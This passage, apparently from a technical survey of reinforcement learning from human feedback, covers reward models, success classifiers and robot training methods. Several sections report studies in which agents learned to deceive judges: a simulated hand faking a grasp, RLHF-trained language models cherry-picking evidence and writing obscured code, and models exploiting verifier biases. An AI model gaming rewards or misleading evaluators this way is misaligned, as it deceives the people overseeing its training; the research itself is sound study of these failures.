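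How often does a trick have to work? If A succeeds at a rate $p_A$, which the judge measures correctly, and B at a rate $p_B$, then B wins when it deceives the judge in more than

$$\frac{p_A - p_B}{1 - p_B}$$

of its failures. In the example this is 56 per cent. But if A succeeds only 1 per cent of the time and B never does, B needs to deceive the judge in just over 1 per cent of its attempts. Sparse rewards are therefore easy to exploit early in training, when real success is too rare to compete with even an unreliable trick.

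Several judges can help if they have different weaknesses. If three people take turns judging and policy B fools only one of them, its average reward is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80/3 = 0.34$, which is again lower than A's. This doesn't help if all three watch the same video from the same misleading angle.

### How agents have misled human judges

A misleading camera angle caused the best-known case of this kind. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with a reward model that learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The people's mistake was systematic because the angle hid the same information from everyone. The researchers added lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

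Language models can mislead people through argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with PPO on two tasks. One model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and defended its choice. The other wrote programs. Then 35 human evaluators judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They could run the programs on their own test cases.

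The training rewards were computed automatically rather than given by people. For the questions, reward models scored the answers, having been trained on human judgements either of answers to this kind of task or of chatbot replies in general. For the programs, a sparse binary reward imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only a few simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

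| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, judgements of chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. In the first case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. When Wen and colleagues considered only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false-positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The model that answered questions had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

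This is strong evidence that a model can learn to exploit human weaknesses from a reward that merely imitates human judgement. Nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception. But the evaluators worked under time pressure, and the models were small and dated from 2023. With more time, people would have caught some of the errors, though each verdict would have cost more.

### Which verifier errors an agent exploits

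Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 studies automatic verifiers, whose errors researchers can vary to measure the effect. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums with several decimal numbers. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could add specific errors to an otherwise perfect verifier and still measure true performance.

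Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector fail. After getting around the fault, both models learned the task.

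Systematic false positives did more harm. When the verifier also accepted answers that were roughly right, it soon approved almost everything, and the model stopped improving. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model that solved 85.6 per cent of the sums under a correct verifier solved 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent when it was "python".

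The words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. "Certainly" stood at the start of an otherwise normal solution. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average true advantage of all answers that contain the word. Common habits with a negative advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive advantage led to a plateau. Habits that were rare at first and had a negative advantage usually disappeared before the model could exploit them. A mistake is therefore hard to find if the agent seldom triggers it by chance and doing so usually spoils a real success.

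The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. When the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors in only one direction, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final result was worse. The model apparently learned to aim too high or too low, whereas allowing errors in both directions had kept the correct answer in the middle of the accepted range.

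Using the perfect verifier on one training step in ten largely prevented a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, most models kept the habit that the faulty verifier wrongly rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning. It is therefore worth finding out how bad a reward program's exploitable errors are before relying on a person's spot checks to repair it.

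Errors that arise naturally can have the same effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with a promising opening. After another model was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs had become the words "Thought Process:". In another study, training against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

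Some systematic errors do not lead to this result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined software tests that accepted some faulty programs but still separated right from wrong on average. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training in any of the three model families, and in one it fell slightly. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into a judge. The model exploited six of them, the first after 68 training steps, and never found the other two.

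Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the agent can reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also find that simple rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct, often written in an unexpected format. At least 99 per cent of the mathematical answers that such checkers accepted were correct. Although a person would recognise more correct answers, replacing such a checker with a person could be a mistake, because the person might also accept persuasive wrong answers, which the agent can learn to produce.

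For physical tasks, a person may be a better judge than a sensor. A sensor that the robot's arm can block gives the same wrong reading each time it is blocked, so the agent can rely on that error. A person who walks around the robot sees it from many angles, and different people notice different things. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues' model did not exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time. Varied human mistakes may protect a reward in the same way, though the experiment with the simulated hand shows that a fixed camera can remove this advantage. Several language models cannot replace several people if the models share the same weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

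### Two levels or more

A scale finer than yes or no lets the judge report partial success, so even an agent that never completes the task can learn from its better attempts. In rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues introduced in 2023, people rate each piece of behaviour on its own, assigning it to one of several classes such as bad, fair or good. A reward model then learns to predict these ratings.

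Extra levels do not always help. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the right button or menu item on a computer screen. A program compared each predicted click with the correct area of the screen. Two levels marked a click as right or wrong, while more levels gave near misses a smaller penalty and clicks near the centre a larger reward.

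| Number of reward levels | Average score on three tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 65.1 |
| 4 | 65.2 |
| 6 | 65.2 |
| 8 | 64.8 |

The differences are too small to show that any of these scales was better. Finer rewards may have helped little because the model already performed well after supervised training, so most groups of eight attempts probably included a success to learn from. Each attempt was also a single click, so there was no long sequence of actions to divide the credit among. The reward was automatic and the learner had no critic, so the test provides little evidence about people who judge long episodes.

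Another problem with human grades is that the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. Suppose quality is measured from 0 to 1, and one policy always produces work of quality 0.5, while another produces 0.8 half the time and 0.1 otherwise. The first is better on average, by 0.50 to 0.45. A harsh judge who reports the fourth power of the quality gives the first policy 0.06 and the second an average of 0.20. The judge ranks every piece of work correctly, but the agent learns the worse policy because only excellent work earns much reward. A yes-or-no verdict avoids this problem when the task can only succeed or fail.

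### A translator trained on imperfect ratings

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) studied how coarse, noisy and harsh ratings affect an actor-critic learner. Their model translated German or Chinese sentences into English and received one rating for each finished translation. Each word was an action, so each rating covered a whole episode, which averaged 18 words. The critic predicted the rating from the source sentence and the words written so far.

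An earlier version failed. Its critic estimated the value of each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary as the next word, and it tended to overestimate the value of words that the model rarely tried. It also divided credit among the words poorly because the rating came only at the end. A critic that predicted a single value for the sentence so far was more reliable.

The researchers simulated the ratings by computing BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, and distorting it to resemble human ratings. They based the distortion on 7,200 sentences that several people had rated. Raters disagreed most about mediocre translations. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. With undistorted ratings, one pass through the training sentences improved the average score by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese.

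| Distortion | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|
| Six or more levels | none |
| Two levels (0 or 1) | smaller, but still at least 1 point |
| 20 per cent of human variance | none |
| Full human variance | about 30 per cent smaller |
| Moderately harsh or generous ratings | at most about 10 per cent smaller |
| Very harsh ratings (fourth power) | up to 35 per cent smaller |

Noise in the ratings did the most damage, while coarse rating scales did little harm unless they had fewer than six levels. Generous ratings did less harm than harsh ones. Very harsh ratings were harmful because they turned a score of 0.3 into 0.008, which left the learner with almost no signal for ordinary translations.

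These results support the theory for errors that the agent cannot exploit. The simulated noise depended on the score but not on the words, so the model could not learn a phrase that raters liked for the wrong reason, as it might have with real people. The model had also trained first on human translations, including those of more than 95 per cent of the sentences it later received ratings for, so it did not have to achieve its first success from scratch. An agent that starts untrained would probably cope less well with ratings that have only two levels.

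### What a trainer's silence means

Live trainers sometimes say neither yes nor no. Their silence may mean something, but an algorithm that records it as a reward of 0 treats it as neutral. Loftin and colleagues argued in 2014 that the meaning of silence depends on the trainer's strategy. Some people reward good actions and ignore bad ones, while others correct mistakes and say nothing when things go well.

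Suppose one trainer praises 80 per cent of correct actions and criticises 20 per cent of wrong ones. If half of the agent's actions are correct, an action that gets no response has an 80 per cent chance of being wrong. If the trainer instead praises 20 per cent of correct actions and criticises 80 per cent of wrong ones, an unanswered action has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. Loftin and colleagues' algorithms take the trainer's strategy into account, and one algorithm infers it from the trainer's earlier reactions. In their user studies, people used different strategies, and the algorithms learned a simple task faster than methods that treated feedback as a number.

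An actor-critic learner makes part of this adjustment by itself. Suppose praise counts as +1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0, and the critic predicts only the next judgement. The first trainer's average judgement is $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$, so silence produces an error of $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$ and works as mild criticism. The second trainer's average is −0.3, so silence produces an error of +0.3 and works as mild praise. COACH multiplies the actor's correction directly by the person's judgement, so it learns nothing from either trainer's silence.

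The critic's adjustment becomes less accurate as the agent improves. When 90 per cent of actions are correct, the first trainer's average judgement rises to 0.7, so each silence produces an error of −0.7. Yet 69 per cent of the actions that meet with silence are correct, because wrong ones have become rare. Praise for other correct actions makes up for this on average, but the corrections become noisier. The problem is worse when the trainer has stopped watching, since the agent cannot distinguish that silence from a deliberate one. A "no opinion" button, or a signal that the trainer is still present, would remove some of the ambiguity without requiring a judgement on every step.

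## Training a model on human labels to supply the reward

A trainer who is allowed to stay silent still has to watch the agent, and deep networks often need more experience than anyone can watch. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) let each agent play an Atari video game for 50 million steps. One observer would need more than 900 hours, or over five months of full-time work, to watch this at normal speed. The researchers used at most 6,800 comparisons, each between two 1.7-second clips. At three to five seconds per answer, a person needs six to nine hours to make all the comparisons, and the clips cover at most 0.7 per cent of the play. A reward model trained on the answers computed the reward for the rest.

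### The labelling loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this method to deep networks after others had tried it on small problems. The loop has five steps:

1. The actor follows its present policy, and the learner stores the resulting behaviour.
2. A person labels a small part of that behaviour.
3. The reward model adjusts its parameters to fit all the labels so far.
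4. The reward model computes a reward for every step, labelled or not, and the critic and actor learn from it.
5. The improved policy reaches new states, the person labels some of these, and the loop continues.

The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because both are networks that output a number for a state. The reward model predicts how a person would judge what the agent is doing now. The critic predicts the sum of the reward model's future outputs, so it also learns the reward model's mistakes.

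The critic also has to adapt to a reward that changes whenever the reward model learns from new labels. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards before. A learner that reuses old experience can instead store the states and actions without their rewards and compute the rewards with the current reward model at each reuse, as Ibarz and colleagues did.

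### What the model learns from a label

For a yes-or-no label, the model outputs a probability $p$ that the person would say yes. With $y = 1$ for yes and $y = 0$ for no, training minimises the cross-entropy

$$L = -\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

If the model gives an attempt a 90 per cent chance of a yes, the loss is 0.11 when the person says yes and 2.30 when the person says no, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

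Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead, because people found it easier to compare two clips consistently than to score them consistently. Their model assigns a reward $\hat r$ to each step and adds up the rewards in each clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat P = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)}.$$

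This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. The loss is again the cross-entropy, with $\hat P$ in place of $p$, and a tie counts as half a preference for each clip. For example, if the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 73 per cent. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they don't. Either way, the correction changes the predicted rewards of all the steps in both clips.

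A single wrong answer can distort the model badly if it contradicts a confident prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from $\hat P$ to $0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$. If the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.0001, the assumption reduces the loss on that answer from 9.2 to 3.0.

Comparisons also cannot determine whether an average step is worth −1 or +1, because adding a constant to every step's reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. In a task that can end, this constant determines whether the agent tries to finish quickly or delays finishing. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, mainly because an ending can reveal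 what the task is, but this also stopped the constant from affecting which behaviour is best.

### Comparisons on Atari and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for seven Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, for eight simulated robot tasks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task before comparing clips lasting one to two seconds. They gave about 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. The agents never received the built-in reward, which the researchers used to measure the results.

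On the robot tasks, learners trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as learners trained on the built-in reward, although training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as computed labels to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved more useful than the built-in reward's small bonus for standing.

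The games were harder, but human labels beat the built-in reward in Enduro, a racing game in which an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one, so the agent had something to learn from before it first passed a car. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even computed labels never matched the built-in reward, though the agents improved a great deal.

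The Enduro result is a good example of human judgement making a sparse reward denser, and it is more convincing because the agent trained on human labels did better by the game's own score. But each human-labelled result comes from a single run. DQN, a different learning algorithm, also does about as well in Enduro with the built-in reward, so the labels made up for a weakness in one algorithm rather than a fault in the game's score.

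The method can also teach behaviour that nobody has written a reward program for. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. One of the researchers made the comparisons. The evidence is a video, since there was no built-in reward to measure the robot's performance.

### What happens when labelling stops early

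In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless, repetitive volleys. The early labels covered play by a weak agent, so the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the missing part mattered in situations the agent reached as it improved.

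The labels in this test came from a program with access to the true score, so they contained no human error. A reward model can go wrong even if every label is right, because it has to estimate the reward for behaviour that nobody has labelled. Labels can be collected less often as training continues. Christiano and colleagues roughly halved the labelling rate each time the amount of training doubled.

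It is less clear which behaviour people should label. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips this way brought no improvement and slowed the updates. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) grouped similar states, asked more questions about groups where earlier answers had contradicted the model, and chose which type of feedback to request, such as approval or correction. This used feedback efficiently in four simulated tasks where a robot had to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. However, the method assumes people answer immediately and accurately, and it has no actor-critic learner.

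On the robot tasks, training on single frames took many more comparisons than training on clips to achieve the same result. People take a while to understand any scene, so they need nearly as long to judge a very short clip as a slightly longer one, and the shorter clip gives the model less information.

### Demonstrations as a source of first successes

A reward model cannot help much if all the clips people compare show similar failures. For example, Ibarz and colleagues found that agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games in which random play hardly ever scores.

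Their remedy was to have the agent first imitate demonstrations, which were recordings of a person playing, and then continue training with rewards from the reward model. This brought large gains in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero and Qbert. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode of play, was enough for a clear improvement, and demonstrations usually halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Combining demonstrations with the reward model also did better than imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games.

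Demonstrations can also supply labels. In some runs, the researchers paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstration as better. In Private Eye, this prevented the serious damage that rewards learned from comparisons had otherwise done to the policy the agent had learned by imitation. However, the demonstrator does not always play better than the agent. In Enduro, the human player was relatively poor, and demonstrations made the agent worse.

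Most of these labels came from the game score rather than from people, and the learner chose actions by their predicted values, without a separate actor. An actor-critic learner also needs a first success.

### Success classifiers and their blind spots

On real robots, the reward model is often a success classifier, a network that predicts from a camera image whether the task is complete. The user supplies pictures of the finished task, such as a book standing on a shelf, and the designer adds pictures of failures. The classifier then gives a reward at every step without anyone having to install sensors.

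A classifier that does well on its test pictures can still fail as a reward. If it wrongly classifies one in every 1,000 unfamiliar states as a success, a robot that passes through 20,000 such states while exploring will receive about 20 false rewards. If the robot can return to even one of the misclassified states, it learns to do so and soon spends most of its time there.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, countered this drift without asking for new labels. Their method, VICE, keeps training the classifier as the agent learns, using the user's pictures as successes and the states the agent currently visits as failures. A state that the classifier wrongly rewards quickly loses that reward, because the agent visits it often and it never appears among the user's examples.

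This also mislabels the agent's real successes as failures, but the effect is milder than it sounds. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of user examples and agent states, and 10 per cent of the agent's states are real successes. Of all the pictures that show success, $1/(1+0.1)$, or 91 per cent, then carry the right label. If the agent succeeds all the time, the share falls to 50 per cent, which is still far above the share for a trick that only the agent uses, which is zero. (VICE also takes into account how likely the policy was to choose each action, which this calculation leaves out.)

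Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once on successes and random behaviour, and with the true binary reward. The learner was TRPO in all three cases. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version in which the agent should stay at the goal.

| Simulated task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
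| Four-legged robot crawling to a goal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal, so the fixed classifier barely got it moving. VICE did better than the true reward on two tasks. Its output rises gradually as the agent approaches the goal, whereas the true reward stays at 0 until the agent arrives. The result for the pushing arm is more reliable than the one for the four-legged robot, whose runs varied widely. VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 example successes, which is a lot for a user to provide.

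### Asking about claimed successes

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced the number of examples by asking the user questions during training. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the image that the classifier rates as the most likely success since the last question, and the user answers yes or no. Only a claimed success can be a false positive, so these questions target the errors that the agent could exploit. They also tried asking about the images the classifier was least certain about, a standard method in machine learning, but this did not work well.

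They combined the questions with VICE and used soft actor-critic, which needs far less robot time because it learns from stored experience. The reward was essentially the logarithm of the predicted success probability. It rises by 2.3 whenever the probability grows tenfold, whether from 0.1 to 1 or from 0.001 to 0.01, so the robot can earn more reward for an attempt that still looks like a failure. This requires the probability to rise gradually, so they also trained the classifier on blends of two images with blended labels. For example, a blend of 70 per cent success and 30 per cent failure gets the label 0.7.

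For each of three real tasks, the user provided 80 pictures of success and then answered 25 to 75 questions. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

| | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book into shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Questions answered | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
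| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VICE and questions to the user complement each other. With questions alone, each "no" removes a false success, but the robot can find new ones faster than the user can reject them at 25 to 75 questions per run. In the combined method, VICE supplies plenty of failures, so a "no" adds nothing and the classifier doesn't store it. A "yes" is valuable because it adds a new kind of success to the examples.

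Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, so the perfect scores do not show that the method always works. The difference from the fixed classifier is still large, and simulations with five training runs per method gave a similar ranking. The cloth task also allowed a direct comparison with an automatic reward that lacked a sensor. When the robot was rewarded for bringing its gripper close to a target position, it moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

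### HIL-SERL: a classifier with human corrections

The best-documented system of this kind is HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). Luo, Xu and colleagues used it to train one or two robot arms on tasks such as plugging memory into a motherboard, fitting a drive belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

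To train the classifier, an operator first steers the robot by hand and collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The operator then adds examples of any cases the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is usually more than 95 per cent accurate on test images. During reinforcement learning, the reward is 1 if the classifier classifies the image as a success and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements in tasks that involve grasping.

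The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning starts. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, predicts the return after a particular action in a particular state, and training minimises the squared error

$$\left(Q(s,a) - \left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\right]\right)^2,$$

where $a'$ is an action that the current policy would choose in the next state. The actor learns to choose actions with high predicted values, while a bonus for randomness keeps it exploring. Because the critic rates actions whoever took them, it can learn from the operator's actions as well as the robot's. This is what makes the method off-policy. Half of each training batch comes from human data and half from the robot's own experience.

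The operator watches the robot practise and, when it gets stuck, can take over with a 3D mouse. The learner stores these corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's experience. Short, specific corrections work best. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the critic then overestimates the value of states from which the robot would have failed on its own.

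The next table gives results for seven of the tasks, with 100 trials each. The imitation policies learned from human data without a reward. They used as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL for the first five tasks, and 50 and 200 demonstrations for the last two.

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
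| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a drive belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Across all 12 tasks, the average success rate was 49.7 per cent for imitation and 100 per cent for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. A discount factor below 1 makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas imitation does not reward finishing faster than the operator.

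This success depended on demonstrations and corrections as well as the classifier. With the same accurate reward but no demonstrations or corrections, the success rate was 0 per cent on all three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations, ten times the usual number, but no corrections, it was 100 per cent for flipping an object, 48 per cent for inserting memory and still 0 per cent for the dashboard, the hardest task.

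The human effort has shifted from labelling to supervision. Labelling takes five minutes, but the operator then supervises the robot for one to six hours, making corrections that become rarer and eventually stop. Jenga whipping is an exception because the movement is too fast to correct, so the robot learned from 30 demonstrations instead.

The robot did not exploit the classifier's errors, although the classifier was wrong in up to 5 per cent of test images. Human guidance is a likely reason. Luo and colleagues mapped the positions the robot visited while learning to insert memory, and these formed a funnel around the demonstrated path, narrowing towards the slot. A robot that stays close to real successes rarely reaches the unfamiliar states where a classifier is unreliable. An agent that explored more widely might need the continued questioning that Singh and colleagues used.

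HIL-SERL has since become a common starting point. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses it as a baseline on five real tasks. It also starts with 20 demonstrations, followed by corrections made with a 3D mouse. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several projects that apply similar human guidance to large pretrained robot models, but criticizes them for using reinforcement learning for the whole task and not specifically addressing changes in the camera images.

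### When people mark every episode

A large pretrained robot model can make it practical again to label every episode. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written command into movements. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) then improved it on tasks such as folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, using a human label of success or failure for each attempt.

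Labelling every attempt is practical here because the robot is slow and already competent. In one laundry experiment, the robot made 1,200 attempts of up to 200 seconds each, or at most 67 hours in total. Labelling them all would take one hour at three seconds per label. The Atari agents needed far more experience because they started with no skill.

The method, called RECAP, turns each label into a reward for every step of the episode:

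$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

A success after 400 steps gives a return of −400, so faster successes get higher returns. The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ has to be large, because if it were 0, ruining the task after 100 steps would give −100, a higher return than succeeding after 400. The person only judges whether the task succeeded, and the program adds the preference for speed.

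The critic, a network with its own language and vision components, learns to predict the return from the camera images and the command, and there is no separate reward model. For an attempt that is going well, this amounts to predicting how many steps remain. The critic learns from the complete return of each episode instead of from TD errors. The researchers found this simple and reliable, but one wrong label affects the target for every step of that episode.

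The critic's predictions then show which parts of an episode helped. RECAP estimates the advantage of each action over the next $N$ steps:

$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the prediction from the images at step $t$. Suppose the critic expects 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects 320. The advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = +30$, because the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it drops the shirt and the critic now expects 500 more steps, the advantage is −150. A single verdict on a whole episode thus becomes a judgement of each movement, and a failed attempt can still contain movements worth repeating.

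During training, the policy receives each action with a line of text that labels its advantage positive or negative relative to a threshold for the task. Human corrections are always labelled positive. The policy learns to reproduce both kinds of action. At run time, it receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went well. The researchers chose this method because the usual actor update needs $\ln \pi(a|s)$, which is hard to compute given how the network generates movements.

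The robot improves gradually over several rounds. Suppose it uses a careless grip 80 per cent of the time and a careful one 20 per cent. The careless grip has a positive advantage in 30 per cent of cases, and the careful grip in 90 per cent. Among actions with a positive advantage, the careful grip makes up $0.18/(0.24+0.18)$, or 43 per cent. After training, the robot will use the careful grip 43 per cent of the time instead of 20. Further rounds of practice, labelling and training can raise the share again.

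On diverse laundry and espresso, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except diverse laundry. The researchers tested three cases in more detail:

| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 2 rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more completions per hour |
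| Assembling boxes | 2 rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | twice as many completions per hour |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 2 rounds of 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

The laundry results are the best evidence for the labels themselves, because no operator corrected the robot during these attempts. Box assembly slowed after the first round before improving in the second, so results from a single round can be misleading. Versions of PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which copies actions in proportion to how well they worked, did much worse on the same laundry data. But PPO normally learns from fresh experience, so it was at a disadvantage with data gathered by other policies.

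Human raters also decided what counted as a success in the evaluation. If they overlooked the same flaw during training and testing, the flawed attempts would still count as successes. Treating every correction as good is also a weakness, because Amin and colleagues themselves say expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. People also still have to reset the scene between attempts, which may well take longer than judging whether an attempt succeeded.

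Other robot models from 2025 also learn to predict how much time remains. According to Amin and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues combined such a critic with PPO, while Ghasemipour and colleagues used REINFORCE. Both groups worked on simpler tasks, such as moving a bowl or pushing objects on a table.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, could do the labelling. The designer would show it the final camera image and ask whether the shirt is folded, instead of training a classifier for each task. Luo and colleagues list rewards from large pretrained models, developed in 2022 and 2023, as one alternative to their own classifier, but they trained a new classifier for each task. Amin and colleagues still used people to label in late 2025, although they name automatic labelling as a way to improve their system.

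The rate at which a trained judge agrees with people is a poor measure of whether it can replace them. If 50 of 1,000 episodes are successes, a judge that labels every episode a failure agrees with people 95 per cent of the time but never gives the agent a reward to learn from. Designers therefore need to measure false-positive and false-negative rates separately. They also need to repeat the measurements as the agent learns, because agreement on demonstrations is weak evidence of how accurate the judge will be once the agent's behaviour has adapted to it.

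A vision-language model tends to repeat its mistakes, so letting it replace people entirely is risky. A safer approach, which follows the method of Singh and colleagues, is for the model to label every episode and a person to check a sample of the attempts it approves. If the agent succeeds in 5 per cent of 10,000 episodes and the model approves 1,000, at least half of those approvals are wrong. A person who checked 100 of them, at three seconds each, would almost certainly discover the problem in about five minutes.

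## Combining human and automatic rewards

A reward program that is bad at recognising success may still measure other things well. If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, a program can reward progress towards the shelf at every step without human help, and go wrong only at the end, when the arm blocks the camera. If the designer discards the program, a person has to teach the robot the easy part too. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human reward as rich in information but flawed, and the task's own reward as poor in information but flawless. An automatic reward is flawless in this sense only if it defines the task rather than measuring a proxy for it.

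### The weighted sum

The simplest combination adds the two rewards, with a weight $\beta$ on the human one:

$$R = R_{\text{auto}} + \beta\, R_{\text{human}}.$$

Suppose the robot can leave the cup at the back of the shelf, where it is safe but hidden by the arm, or on the front edge, where the camera sees it but a knock would tip it off. Over the episode, the program gives 0.2 for the safe position and 1 for the edge, while a person gives +1 and −1. With the human reward weighted by $\beta$, the totals are $0.2+\beta$ and $1-\beta$, so the robot learns the safe position only if $\beta$ is above 0.4. In general, the robot learns the behaviour the person prefers if $\beta$ exceeds the difference in automatic return between the two behaviours divided by the difference in human return (here $0.8/2$).

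How often each reward arrives matters as much as its size. If the program gave the same amounts at each of 100 steps and the person still judged once, then without discounting the automatic gap would be 80, and $\beta$ would have to exceed 40.

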